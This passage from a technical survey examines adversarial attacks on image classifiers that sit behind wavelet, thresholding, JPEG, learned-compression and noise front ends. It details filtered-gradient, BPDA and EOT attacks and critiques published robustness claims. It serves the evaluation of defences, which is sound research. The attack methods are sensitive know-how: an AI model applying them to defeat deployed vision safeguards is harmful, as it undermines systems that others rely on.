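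The low band can also hold the attacker's entire budget. Any perturbation that is constant over each two-by-two block of pixels lies wholly in LL, even if it changes every pixel by the full ε. The attacker does have fewer perturbations to choose from, since LL holds 768 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coefficients after one level and 48 after three. But 48 coefficients amount to a four-by-four colour thumbnail, which is of little use to a classifier either.

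Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, measured how discarding image detail affects the clean accuracy of a network that hasn't been retrained. On 1,000 test images, the accuracy of Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, fell from 95.6% to 90.1% when only the smooth band of a one-level wavelet transform was kept, and to 85.5% with a low-pass Fourier filter.

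They also derived an attack for front ends that discard part of the picture, the filtered gradient attack. Let the columns of D be the patterns that the front end keeps, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The attacker may change only the amounts z of these patterns. By the chain rule, the gradient for z is Dᵀ∇ₓL, and turning it back into a picture gives

D Dᵀ ∇ₓL.

This is the ordinary gradient passed through the defender's filter. If D contains coarse patterns, the result is a low-frequency attack, whose perturbation is smoother than usual and passes through the filter intact.

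The formula is close to the exact gradient but not identical. If the filter is F = DDᵀ and the network behind it takes the filtered picture Fx, the exact gradient is F∇L evaluated at Fx. The filtered gradient attack of Shaham and colleagues filters the gradient but evaluates it at the unfiltered picture x. Their other white-box attack, BPDA, evaluates the gradient at Fx but doesn't filter it. For a linear filter, the exact gradient takes no more computation than either approximation, so there is no reason to use them. Both attacks also took only one step, so the accuracy that some filters kept in these tests is weak evidence of how they would do against PGD.

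Taking the sign of the gradient after filtering wastes some of the perturbation budget, because the sign jumps from −1 to +1 where a smooth gradient crosses zero, and the front end discards the fine detail in that jump. An attack within an ℓ2 budget avoids this by using the gradient itself.

Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *WaveTransform*, search in the sub-bands directly:

1. Add random noise within the budget to the picture.
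2. Split the result into LL, LH, HL and HH.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for the chosen sub-bands, through the inverse transform and the network, and move their coefficients by a fixed amount in the direction of its sign.
4. Rebuild the picture and clip its pixels to the budget.
5. Stop if the label is wrong, and otherwise return to the second step.

They ran 20 steps from each of 20 random starts at ℓ∞ 8/255. The classifiers were ordinary networks with no wavelet front end, a ResNet-50 for the first two datasets and a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey pictures of clothing. The table gives accuracy in percent:

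| Sub-bands under attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.38 | 75.29 | 87.88 |
| LL | 3.11 | 0.01 | 59.04 |
| HH | 13.77 | 0.54 | 80.56 |
| LH, HL and HH | 1.03 | 0.01 | 70.04 |
| All four | 0.16 | 0.01 | 58.36 |

Attacking LL alone was almost as effective as attacking all the bands, which is strong evidence against the assumption that adversarial noise is mostly fine-grained. The bands are not perfectly separated, because the random start puts some noise in all of them and clipping pixels can move part of a change from one band to another. But random noise of this size is far less harmful than an optimised perturbation, so it is unlikely to explain a fall from 94% to 3%.

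Working in sub-bands does not make the attack stronger. Ordinary PGD, at a nearly equal budget of 0.03, reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0.06%, slightly below the 0.16% under the four-band attack. Attacking one band at a time is useful for a builder who is considering which sub-bands to drop, because it shows beforehand how well an attacker would do with the rest.

### Published gains, by budget and attack

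The adversarial tests in *WaveCNet* used images made by attacking a different network, Inception-v3, so the attacks did not use gradients from the wavelet layers that replace the network's subsampling steps. An unmodified ResNet-101 classified 53.94% of the PGD images correctly, whereas a direct attack usually reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to near zero. Most of the wavelet versions scored about three percentage points higher. The best gained 4.35 points, and the one with the longest filters lost 0.20.

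Even this gain may come from higher clean accuracy rather than robustness. In the same study, replacing subsampling with Haar wavelets raised ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 69.76% to 71.47%, and a network that is more accurate on clean images will often be more accurate on weakly attacked ones too.

PGD is also an odd choice for this kind of test, because its many steps can fit the perturbation so closely to the network under attack that it works less well on others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) attacked the neural network VGG16 and passed the altered CIFAR-10 pictures to simple classifiers that used histograms of oriented gradients, which are hand-designed features that count edge directions in small cells. Single-step FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD did on every classical classifier. Across all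 the classifiers, including a small neural network, accuracy fell by 16.6% to 59.1% of its clean value, although the attack made no use of the hand-designed features.

Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, ran a better test. Their front end cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a sum of 64 waves. It replaces the first few trained layers. The attacker ran 100 steps of white-box PGD on the pixels, through the transform, with budgets of 0.003 and 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are about 0.8/255 and 2.6/255. All the figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent:

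| Network | Clean | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.0 | 60.8 | 24.1 |
| ResNet-18, cosine front end | 78.0 | 62.7 | 26.4 |
| EfficientNet | 79.8 | 26.8 | 0.2 |
| EfficientNet, cosine front end | 77.0 | 52.9 | 8.6 |
| DenseNet | 79.2 | 19.6 | 0.8 |
| DenseNet, cosine front end | 77.1 | 58.4 | 18.5 |

The transform is complete and preserves energy, so filtering cannot explain the gains. The gains were also uneven, which suggests another cause. At the smaller budget, the same transform added 2 points to ResNet-18 and 39 to DenseNet. Replacing the early layers changes the network's size, its resolution and what it learns. Liao and colleagues compared the cosine layer with a trainable one of the same kernel size and concluded that the low-frequency channels contributed most to the robustness. The gains are real at small budgets, but even the larger budget is only a third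 of the usual 8/255.

They also attacked the coefficients directly. At the larger coefficient budget, this reduced most of the networks with a cosine front end to zero or near-zero accuracy. This does not refute the pixel results, because the coefficient and pixel budgets are not equivalent. Even the smaller coefficient budget, 0.003 of the coefficient range, allowed pixel values to change by up to 0.122, or about 31 levels out of 255.

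The effect of the budget is clearest in Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*. They gave ResNet-20 a much wider first layer, with 256 filters of 15 by 15 pixels instead of 16 filters of 3 by 3, followed by max pooling over 5 by 5 pixels. Training sets these filters, so this is not a fixed front end, but it tests the same idea that the first layer can stop adversarial noise. The attacks were white-box and passed through the layer. On CIFAR-10 the results, in percent, were:

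| ε | Ordinary network, AutoAttack | Wide first layer, PGD | Wide first layer, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 11.40 | 60.23 | 55.23 |
| 2/255 | 0.06 | 36.79 | 27.12 |
| 4/255 | 0.00 | 11.02 | 2.97 |
| 8/255 | – | 0.85 | 0.00 |

The main results use perturbations of 1/255, where the gain is large. Almost none of that gain remains at 4/255. Clean accuracy also fell from 91% to 83%. Suresh and colleagues also report beating adversarial training at 1/255, but the network in that comparison had trained on single-step attacks at 8/255. That training had reduced its clean accuracy in exchange for protection against perturbations eight times larger than those in the test.

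They also tested the parts of the layer separately. Under PGD at 1/255, larger filters raised accuracy from 27% to 46%, max pooling to 45%, and extra filters to 30%. A fixed bank of large filters might therefore capture some of the benefit, though this experiment does not show that untrained filters would do as well.

Scattering features have also been used to detect adversarial inputs. In *On the adversarial robustness of hand-crafted features*, Xue, Wu and Abhayaratne (2025) compute a score from the difference in robustness between scattering features and a network's own features. Using this score, they detected adversarial inputs on ImageNet with an average accuracy of 87.28% across several attacks. A second method uses the score during training to set how strongly to penalise the network for responding sharply to small changes in the input.

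The abstract reports no attack that differentiates through the scattering transform to fool both the detector and the classifier. An attacker could simply maximise L(h(x + δ), y) − λs(x + δ), where s is the detector's score and λ sets the weight on evasion. If the score has a usable gradient, PGD can optimise both terms together. Until a detector has been tested against such an attack, its measured accuracy applies only to attackers who don't know about it.

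The best evidence at the full budget comes from averaging over small translations. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, move the picture by every whole-pixel offset up to d in each direction, run the network's feature layers on each copy, shift the features back and average them. With d = 3 there are 49 copies. The method needs no training, and they applied it to a ResNet-18 that had already gone through adversarial training. With CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ 8/255, accuracy in percent was:

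| Network and attacker | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 85.02 | 46.37 | 44.11 |
| Averaging, attacker ignores it | 84.93 | 55.17 | 49.78 |
| Averaging, attacker differentiates through every copy | 84.93 | 52.39 | – |

Against PGD, the gain from averaging fell from 8.8 points to 6.0 when the attack took the averaging into account. The gain may be even smaller, because AutoAttack reduced the averaged network's accuracy to 49.78% while ignoring the averaging, a lower accuracy than under the PGD attack that accounted for it. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 49.78%, and running AutoAttack through all the copies could lower it further.

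The theory behind the method has the same weakness. If a perturbation's effects on the features of different copies are uncorrelated, averaging N copies divides its typical effect by √N, so 49 copies reduce it to 14%. If the effects have a correlation of 0.4, the same 49 copies reduce it only to 64%. An attacker who knows the offsets will look for perturbations whose effects are correlated.

Lao and colleagues count the adaptive attack's memory use as a further defence, since it rose from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes on one 224-pixel image. But the attacker can process the copies one at a time, computing their average in a first pass and adding up their gradients in a second. This takes longer but needs little more memory than an attack on one copy.

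### What training can still gain

A front end that preserves all the information might still lead training to a different, more robust classifier. With a plain linear front end and the simplest kind of back end, it does not. Suppose the first trained layer is fully connected and has weights u on the coefficients. Its output u·Wx equals v·x, where v = Wᵀu holds the weights that it effectively applies to the pixels. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes u by −ηW∇ᵥL, so it changes v by

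−ηWᵀW∇ᵥL = −η∇ᵥL.

A network without the front end would take the same step. If both networks also start from independent Gaussian weights of the same size, the front end makes no difference to what they learn.

Rescaling affects training, even though the back end could in principle undo it. If an orthogonal front end multiplies the finest sub-bands by 0.1, the gradients for the weights on those sub-bands shrink tenfold, and so does the effect of each weight change. The network therefore learns to use fine detail a hundred times more slowly and may come to rely on coarser structure. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, cancel part of this effect.

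Convolutional back ends differ further from the simple case because a small filter on a coarse sub-band covers many pixels and normalisation layers rescale whole channels. A magnitude step changes the function more fundamentally because no linear layer can reproduce it. A fixed transform can change the trained model in all these ways, but none of them makes it robust by design.

In the results above, every defended network with substantial white-box accuracy at 8/255 had adversarial training. A front end therefore seems more promising as an aid to adversarial training than as a defence by itself. On ImageNet, the wide first layer of Suresh and colleagues gave no useful protection by itself. After training on one-step attacks at 4/255, their ResNet-50 reached 61.67% on clean pictures and 52.95% under AutoAttack at 1/255. They compare it with another group's earlier adversarially trained ResNet-50,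 which scored 58.09% and 24.32%. The difference is large, but the first layer may not explain all of it, because the two networks' training also differed.

Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, built fixed Haar filters into the pooling of a wide residual network and trained it adversarially. They report better robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under tests that included adaptive attacks and AutoAttack, and found Haar the most suitable of the wavelets they compared. Their theory bounds the size of wavelet coefficients for smooth functions, but not how the rest of the network responds to those coefficients. The benefit may also depend on the training method, since wavelet subsampling did not stop a wide network from collapsing under the low-compute single-step training that Grabinski and colleagues used.

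A fair test would be to train one back end adversarially with and without the front end, using the same attack and the same amount of computation. The transform adds little computation, because its transpose takes about as many multiplications as the transform itself. The enlarged first layer adds much more. With three undecimated levels before a ResNet-50, it increases the computation for each attack step during training by about a quarter.

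## Attacking front ends that threshold, quantise or compress

A complete wavelet transform passes every perturbation on to the back end, so a front end meant to remove perturbations must also discard information. The usual method is to set the small wavelet coefficients to zero, then invert the transform to produce an image for an ordinary classifier. Most of a photograph's coefficients are close to zero and a few are large, whereas a small change to every pixel tends to spread thinly over all of them. Setting the small coefficients to zero should therefore remove much of the perturbation and little of the picture.

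### What thresholding and rounding remove

Hard thresholding keeps every coefficient c whose magnitude exceeds a threshold t and sets the rest to zero. Soft thresholding also moves the surviving coefficients towards zero by t:

S(c) = sign(c) · max(0, |c| − t)

With t = 5, three coefficients behave like this:

| | Before thresholding | After soft thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 20, 4, −1 | 15, 0, 0 |
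| Small perturbation | 20, 4.8, −3 | 15, 0, 0 |
| Slightly larger perturbation | 20, 6, −3 | 15, 1, 0 |
| Better-placed perturbation | 22, 4, −1 | 17, 0, 0 |

Thresholding removes the first perturbation. The second raises the middle coefficient above the threshold, so part of the perturbation passes through. The third has the smallest ℓ2 norm, but all of it passes through because it changes a coefficient that was already above the threshold.

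Hard thresholding can enlarge a change in a coefficient. For example, raising the middle coefficient from 4 to 6 changes its output from 0 to 6. Soft thresholding with a fixed t never enlarges a change.

Choosing the threshold t is difficult because an attacker can change a coefficient by much more than a small threshold removes. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can move a one-level Haar detail coefficient by 16. If that coefficient starts at zero, soft thresholding with t = 5 still leaves it at 11. A threshold of 16 would block the change but would also delete much of the picture's fine texture.

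*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* uses BayesShrink, which sets a threshold of about σ²/σₓ for each sub-band, where σ is an assumed noise level and σₓ is the spread of the sub-band's coefficients. With σ = 0.04 and pixel values from 0 to 1, a spread of 0.08 gives a threshold of 0.02, or about five grey levels. Doubling the spread halves the threshold, so an attacker who adds detail to a sub-band also weakens the filter for the rest of that sub-band.

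JPEG compression instead rounds the coefficients of an 8 by 8 cosine transform, the same transform used in the front end of Liao and colleagues. It divides each coefficient by a step size from a table, rounds the result to a whole number and, on decoding, multiplies by the step size again. *Investigating Image Applications Based on Spatial-Frequency Transform and Deep Learning Techniques* (Zheng, 2020) cites a finding that more than 90% of the coefficients can become zero.

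With a step size of 10, a coefficient of 23 rounds to 20. A perturbation that raises it to 24.9 has no effect after rounding, but one that raises it to 25.1 changes the output to 30. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can move any single coefficient by at least 52 by matching the signs of the changes to that coefficient's cosine pattern. The largest step size in JPEG's standard brightness table at quality 75 is 61, so every coefficient is within 30.5 of a rounding boundary, and the attacker can push any single coefficient across one.

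### How rounding masks the gradient

Rounding is a step function, so its slope is zero between jumps and undefined at them. The chain rule multiplies the back end's gradient by this slope, so the pixel gradient is zero almost everywhere. This stalls PGD, even if an adversarial image lies just beyond the next jump. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* calls this kind of gradient masking "shattered gradients", a term that also covers gradients that exist but are wrong.

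Soft thresholding masks only part of the gradient, since its slope is zero below the threshold and one above it. In the three-coefficient example, only the first coefficient has a nonzero gradient. PGD can therefore find the better-placed perturbation, but the gradient doesn't show that raising the second coefficient by slightly more than 1 would also have an effect.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

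BPDA gives the attacker a slope to follow. In its simplest form, the substitute for the front end T is the identity:

1. Run the real front end forwards to get u = T(x), and compute the loss L(g(u), y).
2. Run the back end backwards to get v = ∇ᵤL, the gradient for the front end's output.
3. Use v as the gradient for the pixels, as if T had returned x unchanged.
4. Take a PGD step and clip the result to the budget.
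5. Repeat, and judge success only by the label that the real system returns.

The identity is a suitable stand-in for rounding in BPDA's backward pass because the rounded output rises, on average, as much as the input. Suppose a coefficient of 23 is rounded to the nearest 10, giving 20, and the loss rises by 0.03 for each unit of the rounded value. The true gradient with respect to the original coefficient is zero, but BPDA uses 0.03. A first step of 1.5 takes the coefficient to 24.5, which still rounds to 20, so the loss doesn't change. A second step takes it to 26, which rounds to 30, and the loss rises by about 0.3. An attack that stops after one step without gain would miss this increase. Such steps are one reason BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

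An attacker can use the identity for the whole front end only if T(x) is an image that closely resembles x. If T instead returns thresholded wavelet coefficients, the attacker can use the identity for the threshold alone and the exact transpose Wᵀ for the transform.

Other front ends need a smooth substitute s, with s(x) ≈ T(x). Step 3 then uses Jₛ(x)ᵀv, where Jₛ(x) is the matrix of slopes of s. *Obfuscated Gradients* attacks thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The identity can't serve as s here because the output has a different shape from the input, so the attackers replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. On CIFAR-10 at an ε of 0.031 (about 8/255), accuracy was 50% under the defenders' own attack and 0% under BPDA.

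Adversarial training against the defenders' own attack, which was weaker than BPDA, had raised their figure for accuracy under attack to 80%. BPDA reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

The substitute should be used only in the backward pass. Using it in the forward pass as well produces adversarial images for a different system from the one under attack. In the tests in *Obfuscated Gradients*, this was much less effective or failed completely.

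### Choosing a substitute and spotting a poor one

When there is no known smooth formula for a front end, the attacker can train a network to imitate it. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Keep It Real* with a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image and enlarges it again to produce another image. They trained it on each front end's inputs and outputs, adding noise to most of the training images to resemble an attack.

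Their front ends were JPEG and several learned compressors, which are neural networks that reduce a picture to a short code and rebuild it. Training sets a learned compressor's filters, so it is not a fixed front end, but the attack works in the same way. These are the accuracies, in percent, of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255:

| Compressor | Clean | Attacker ignores it | Own gradient | Identity BPDA | U-Net BPDA |
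|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 18.7 | 5.2 |
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 44.7 | 24.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 56.4 | 47.6 |

For JPEG, "own gradient" means the gradient of a version with smoothed rounding. The U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and the others for 10, so the last two columns overstate the U-Net's advantage over the identity.

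Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. PGD through its own gradient did no damage, while the U-Net attack reduced accuracy to 1%. Räber and colleagues confirmed the cause by replacing the gradient with a random vector. After 400 steps, accuracy was 79.2% with the random vector and 78.9% with the real gradient, so the real gradient guided the attack no better than noise.

For HiFiC and CRDR, by contrast, attacks worked much better with the models' own gradients than with either substitute, including the U-Net with its extra steps. A low success rate under BPDA is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the front end has a usable gradient of its own.

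An attacker can also use a simpler version of the defence as the substitute. Räber and colleagues defended a classifier with 50 successive rounds of JPEG and attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255. PGD through all 50 rounds left 67.9% accuracy, close to the 69.9% on clean pictures. When they ran PGD through only one round, accuracy under the same 50-round defence fell to 7.1%, so the extra rounds had mainly made the gradient less useful to the attacker.

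The attack uses the gradient of the substitute s, so s must match how the front end T's output changes with its input, as well as the output itself. The attacker can check this directly by adding perturbations δ of about the size of the budget and comparing s(x + δ) − s(x) with T(x + δ) − T(x). The attacker should also confirm that the loss through the real system rises during the attack, and that the final image does more damage than random noise of the same size.

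One of Räber and colleagues' own substitutes failed this last check. They trained a U-Net to imitate a purifier based on a diffusion model, which rebuilds the picture from partly random noise and returns visibly different results on each run. On 100 pictures at the usual budget of 8/255, accuracy was 68% before the attack and 69% after it. Even at 64/255, accuracy was 12% under the attack and 27% under random noise. They then attacked a nine-step version of the purifier through its true gradient, averaged over random draws. This reduced accuracy at 8/255 to roughly 20%, so the earlier 69% reflected the poor quality of the substitute.

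### Input transformations and Pixel Deflection

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five front ends on ImageNet in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. Besides JPEG, random cropping and rounding each pixel value to 3 bits, they proposed two more elaborate ones. Total variation minimisation drops about half the pixels at random and reconstructs the smoothest picture that fits the rest. Image quilting replaces small patches with similar ones from a library of a million clean patches.

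"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" reported that its best defence stopped 60% of strong grey-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box ones. In its grey-box setting, the attacker had the network's weights but did not know about the transform. Even without that knowledge, JPEG compression and 3-bit rounding were weak defences once the attacker had access to the network retrained on transformed images.

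Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transform should be random and non-differentiable, and they saw it as a weakness of adversarial training that attackers can use the resulting network's gradient. BPDA undermines this argument because it needs only an approximate gradient. For JPEG and 3-bit rounding, *Obfuscated Gradients* used the gradient of the identity function as the approximation. For total variation minimisation and quilting, it combined BPDA with EOT, which averages gradients over random draws. At the smallest perturbation Guo and colleagues had considered, accuracy under the strongest of the defences fell to 0%, and the attackers could choose the wrong label every time.

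Pixel Deflection followed a similar course. It replaces 100 pixels with randomly chosen neighbours, mostly in the background, and then applies soft wavelet thresholding. The original tests used ResNet-50 and ImageNet pictures that it labelled correctly before any attack. The attackers did not take the defence into account. The last column takes a majority vote over ten random runs, and all the figures are accuracy in percent:

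| Attack | No defence | JPEG alone | Wavelet denoising alone | Pixel Deflection with denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| FGSM | 20.0 | 49.1 | 40.6 | 81.5 |
| FGSM in many steps | 14.1 | 49.1 | 31.2 | 83.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.8 | 85.5 | 95.4 | 98.0 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label. Wavelet denoising undid nearly all of its damage but less than a quarter of the damage from many-step FGSM. A threshold's apparent protection therefore depends heavily on the attack used to test it, even when no attack adapts to the threshold.

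The original study left out PGD on the grounds that it scaled poorly to large images. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran PGD with BPDA on the original code at ℓ∞ 4/255, a tighter limit than in the original tests, and reduced accuracy to 0%. They also forced a randomly chosen label on 97% of images. Because the defence is randomised, they counted a success only if that label appeared in at least nine of ten runs.

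In the same work, Athalye and Carlini tested a trained denoising network, which is smooth and has no randomness. Plain PGD through the whole system reduced its accuracy to 0% without a substitute. Both defences removed noise from ordinary adversarial pictures, but this gave neither any protection against an attacker who included the denoiser in the search.

### Keeping only the largest coefficients

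Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) analysed this kind of defence theoretically in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*. Their front end keeps the K largest of an image's N coefficients, typically 1% to 5% of them, and sets the rest to zero. They proved that, for a linear classifier with random weights, this reduces the effect of an ℓ∞ attack to roughly K/N of its size without the front end.

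The result holds while the perturbation leaves the choice of kept coefficients unchanged. A sufficient condition is

λ > 2ε · maxₖ ‖ψₖ‖₁,

where λ is the magnitude of the smallest kept coefficient and ‖ψₖ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the pattern that belongs to coefficient k. With three Haar levels, the coarsest patterns cover 64 pixels with weights of ±⅛, which sum to 8. A budget of 8 levels then requires λ > 128. At the finest scale, a straight edge reaches that value only if its two sides differ by more than 128 grey levels, so the guarantee excludes most of a photograph's detail.

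The front end does not mask gradients in this regime, because for a given picture it is a fixed linear projection and the attacker can project the gradient onto the kept patterns. It is unclear whether the factor K/N still holds after training. The proof treats the weights as random and unrelated to the pictures, but training may strengthen the response to the kept coefficients, as it may for a back end that receives only LL. The reduction could then be much smaller.

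Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report that their defence withstands BPDA. Their experiments use MNIST, whose images are mostly blank and can be represented with few coefficients, so the sparsity condition is easier to meet than it would be on photographs.

### JPEG in 2025, and DRIFT

More recent tests of JPEG agree with the early ones. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) placed JPEG compression in front of two convolutional networks and two transformers on ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255 in ℓ∞ norm. The transformer ViT-B/16 kept 38.1% accuracy under AutoAttack when the attack ignored the compression. When the attack used BPDA and EOT, accuracy fell to 0% on all four networks.

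The DRIFT defence puts four small filters in front of a frozen classifier and picks one at random for each prediction. Each filter is a pair of 3 by 3 convolutions whose output is added to the image. Training rewards correct labels on clean images and on images attacked through the classifier alone. It also penalises filters whose gradients point in similar directions, so that a perturbation made for one should fail on another. Because its filters are trained, DRIFT is not a fixed front end.

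On ResNet-v2, Guesmi and Shafique report 84.66% clean accuracy and 58.73% accuracy under AutoAttack with BPDA and EOT. The 50.12% accuracy under AutoAttack with true gradients and EOT is more relevant, because the filters are differentiable and BPDA with the identity discards their gradients.

Even that attack was weak. It averaged five random draws per step, and on ViT-B/16 the accuracy under PGD depended strongly on this number:

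| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

The theory behind DRIFT bounds how well a perturbation made for one filter works on the others, but an attacker can optimise against all four together. If the four gradients are at right angles (complete divergence) and equal in length, their sum lies at 60 degrees to each of them, so an ℓ2 step along the sum still raises every loss at half the rate of an equal step made for one filter.

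In the ablation tests, the separation penalties barely changed ResNet-v2's accuracy against an attacker who ignored the filters (75.7% without them, 76.2% with them), but raised it from 3.7% to 53.8% against an adaptive one. The penalties may have made adversarial pictures rarer, or they may have made the attack worse at finding them. To rule out gradient masking, Guesmi and Shafique compared gradients with measured slopes of the loss in random directions. Their median gradient length was 1.67, which implies a typical slope of only about 0.004 along a random direction in a picture of 150,528 values. The median errors they report are between 0.005 and 0.008, as large as the slopes, so the check provides little evidence against masking.

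An independent attack would need to:

- compute the true gradient through all four filters at every step and average them exactly, which takes four passes and is cheaper than five random draws
- run for hundreds of steps from several starting points, since the published attacks used 40
- report accuracy under each filter, and the share of pictures that all four label correctly, because an attacker who can resubmit a picture needs only one failure
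- use several thousand pictures. Many of the published percentages are exact multiples of 1/189 (58.73% is 111/189), which suggests a very small test set.

### Compressors that invent detail

In Räber and colleagues' tests, the compressors MRIC and CRDR resisted attacks best. Both have a setting for realism, which means that the rebuilt pictures are statistically similar to natural ones. A compressor without realism leaves blurred or blocky areas where it has discarded detail, while a realistic one fills them with plausible texture, such as invented leaves on a tree. At high realism and 4/255, MRIC kept 39.0% accuracy, more than CRDR, but it was tested against fewer kinds of attack.

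Besides the attacks in the table above, they tried to make CRDR distort the picture as much as possible, which left 55.7% accuracy at 4/255. They also attacked CRDR through its gradient at other realism settings, which left 34.5% and was slightly stronger than using the gradient at the defender's own setting.

The number of steps made a larger difference. The table gives percentage accuracy on 5,000 images under PGD using CRDR's own gradient. Clean accuracy was 46.1% at low realism and 62.0% at high realism.

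| Steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2 | 36.1 | 8.6 | 24.4 |
| 50 | 9.4 | 23.3 | 3.1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 20.8 | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| 400 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

About half of the ten-step accuracy at 4/255 was therefore due to stopping the attack early. The high-realism version still did better than the low-realism version under the longer attack, and its higher clean accuracy explains only part of the difference. At 4/255, the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism version kept 17%.

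Räber and colleagues attribute the difference to realism itself. They argue that realistic output resembles the pictures the classifier was trained on, and that the invented texture can cover what remains of the perturbation. To test whether gradient masking could explain the difference instead, they measured how rough the loss is around attacked pictures. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.33 at low realism and 0.32 at high realism, compared with 0.05 for the classifier alone. This supports their claim that realism adds no further masking. It also suggests, as they acknowledge, that both versions of CRDR mask the gradient to some extent, so a better attack could lower all the reported accuracies under attack.

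Compression made networks that were already robust perform worse under attack. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of eleven leading models from RobustBench. Under PGD at 4/255, these models scored between 58.0% and 70.7% without the compressor, and each scored 3.9 to 6.0 points lower with it. They suggest that compression may discard features the robust models rely on, or that those models fit the exact kind of noise PGD produces, but they tested neither explanation.

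## Attacking front ends that add noise

Random noise changes the gradient every time the attacker computes it, whereas rounding stalls the attacker by making the gradient zero. The designs closest to a wavelet front end add the noise after the fixed filters, so the back end receives T(x) + n, where n is a new set of random numbers for every prediction.

During training, the noise shows the back end many versions of the same coefficients, which encourages it to give one label to the whole neighbourhood of T(x). Noise also makes weak coefficients less useful than strong ones. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it hardly affects a coefficient of 5 but swamps one of 0.05, so the back end has to rely on strong features, much as it would behind a threshold. At test time, an attacker may know the filters and the noise distribution, but not the noise values that will be drawn for the next prediction.

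Adding noise to a front end's output makes a harmful direction harder to find, but the noise need not cancel a perturbation along that direction once the attacker has found it. On CIFAR-10, a scattering front end produces 15,552 values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 has an ℓ2 length of about 25, while a perturbation within ℓ∞ 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. But the noise is spread over 15,552 directions, and its typical size along any one of them is only 0.2. If the front end preserves the perturbation's maximum length of 1.74, the perturbation is nearly nine times as large as the noise along its own direction.

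### Averaging the gradient

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, finds that direction by averaging. The attacker maximises the average loss over the noise, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. With N independent draws n₁ to n_N, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(g(T(x) + nᵢ), y),

and PGD uses the sign of ĝ as usual.

Suppose one pixel's gradient has standard deviation s across draws. The variances of independent draws add, so the sum of N gradients has variance Ns². Dividing the sum by N gives the average and divides the variance by N², which leaves s²/N. The average's typical error is therefore s/√N, and halving it takes four times as many draws.

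If the pixel's true average gradient is 0.001, s is 0.004 and the spread follows a bell curve, a single draw gives the wrong sign about 40% of the time. Averaging ten draws reduces this to 21%, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.6%. PGD tolerates some wrong signs because it changes thousands of pixels at once and can correct a pixel at a later step.

An attack with 20 steps and 10 noise draws per step needs 200 forward and backward passes per picture instead of 20, or two million instead of 200,000 for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. If the noise is added after the filters, the attacker can compute T(x) once per step, run only the back end ten times, average the gradients with respect to the coefficients and send that average back through the filters once. The front end then runs 20 times per picture and the back end 200 times.

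Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, asked how often attackers need EOT's averaging of gradients over random draws. They took five random defences that earlier attackers had broken with EOT and attacked them again with one draw per step. Plain PGD still succeeded on 96% to 100% of pictures, and in four of the five cases it needed fewer gradient computations than the original attack. When the steps are small, each one starts from nearly the same picture as the last but with fresh noise, so PGD averages over the noise across steps without EOT.

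Stronger noise changed the result. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on ImageNet pictures, an attack using 100 steps and 10 noise draws per step made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label on 40.3% of pictures. An attack using 1,000 steps and one draw per step succeeded on 34.8%. Both attacks computed 1,000 gradients per picture.

Noise also makes success harder to define, because the classifier can give the same picture different labels on different runs. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should judge the classifier's average output, and that an attacker should use enough draws to estimate this average before declaring success. It gives 10 to 30 as the usual number of EOT draws.

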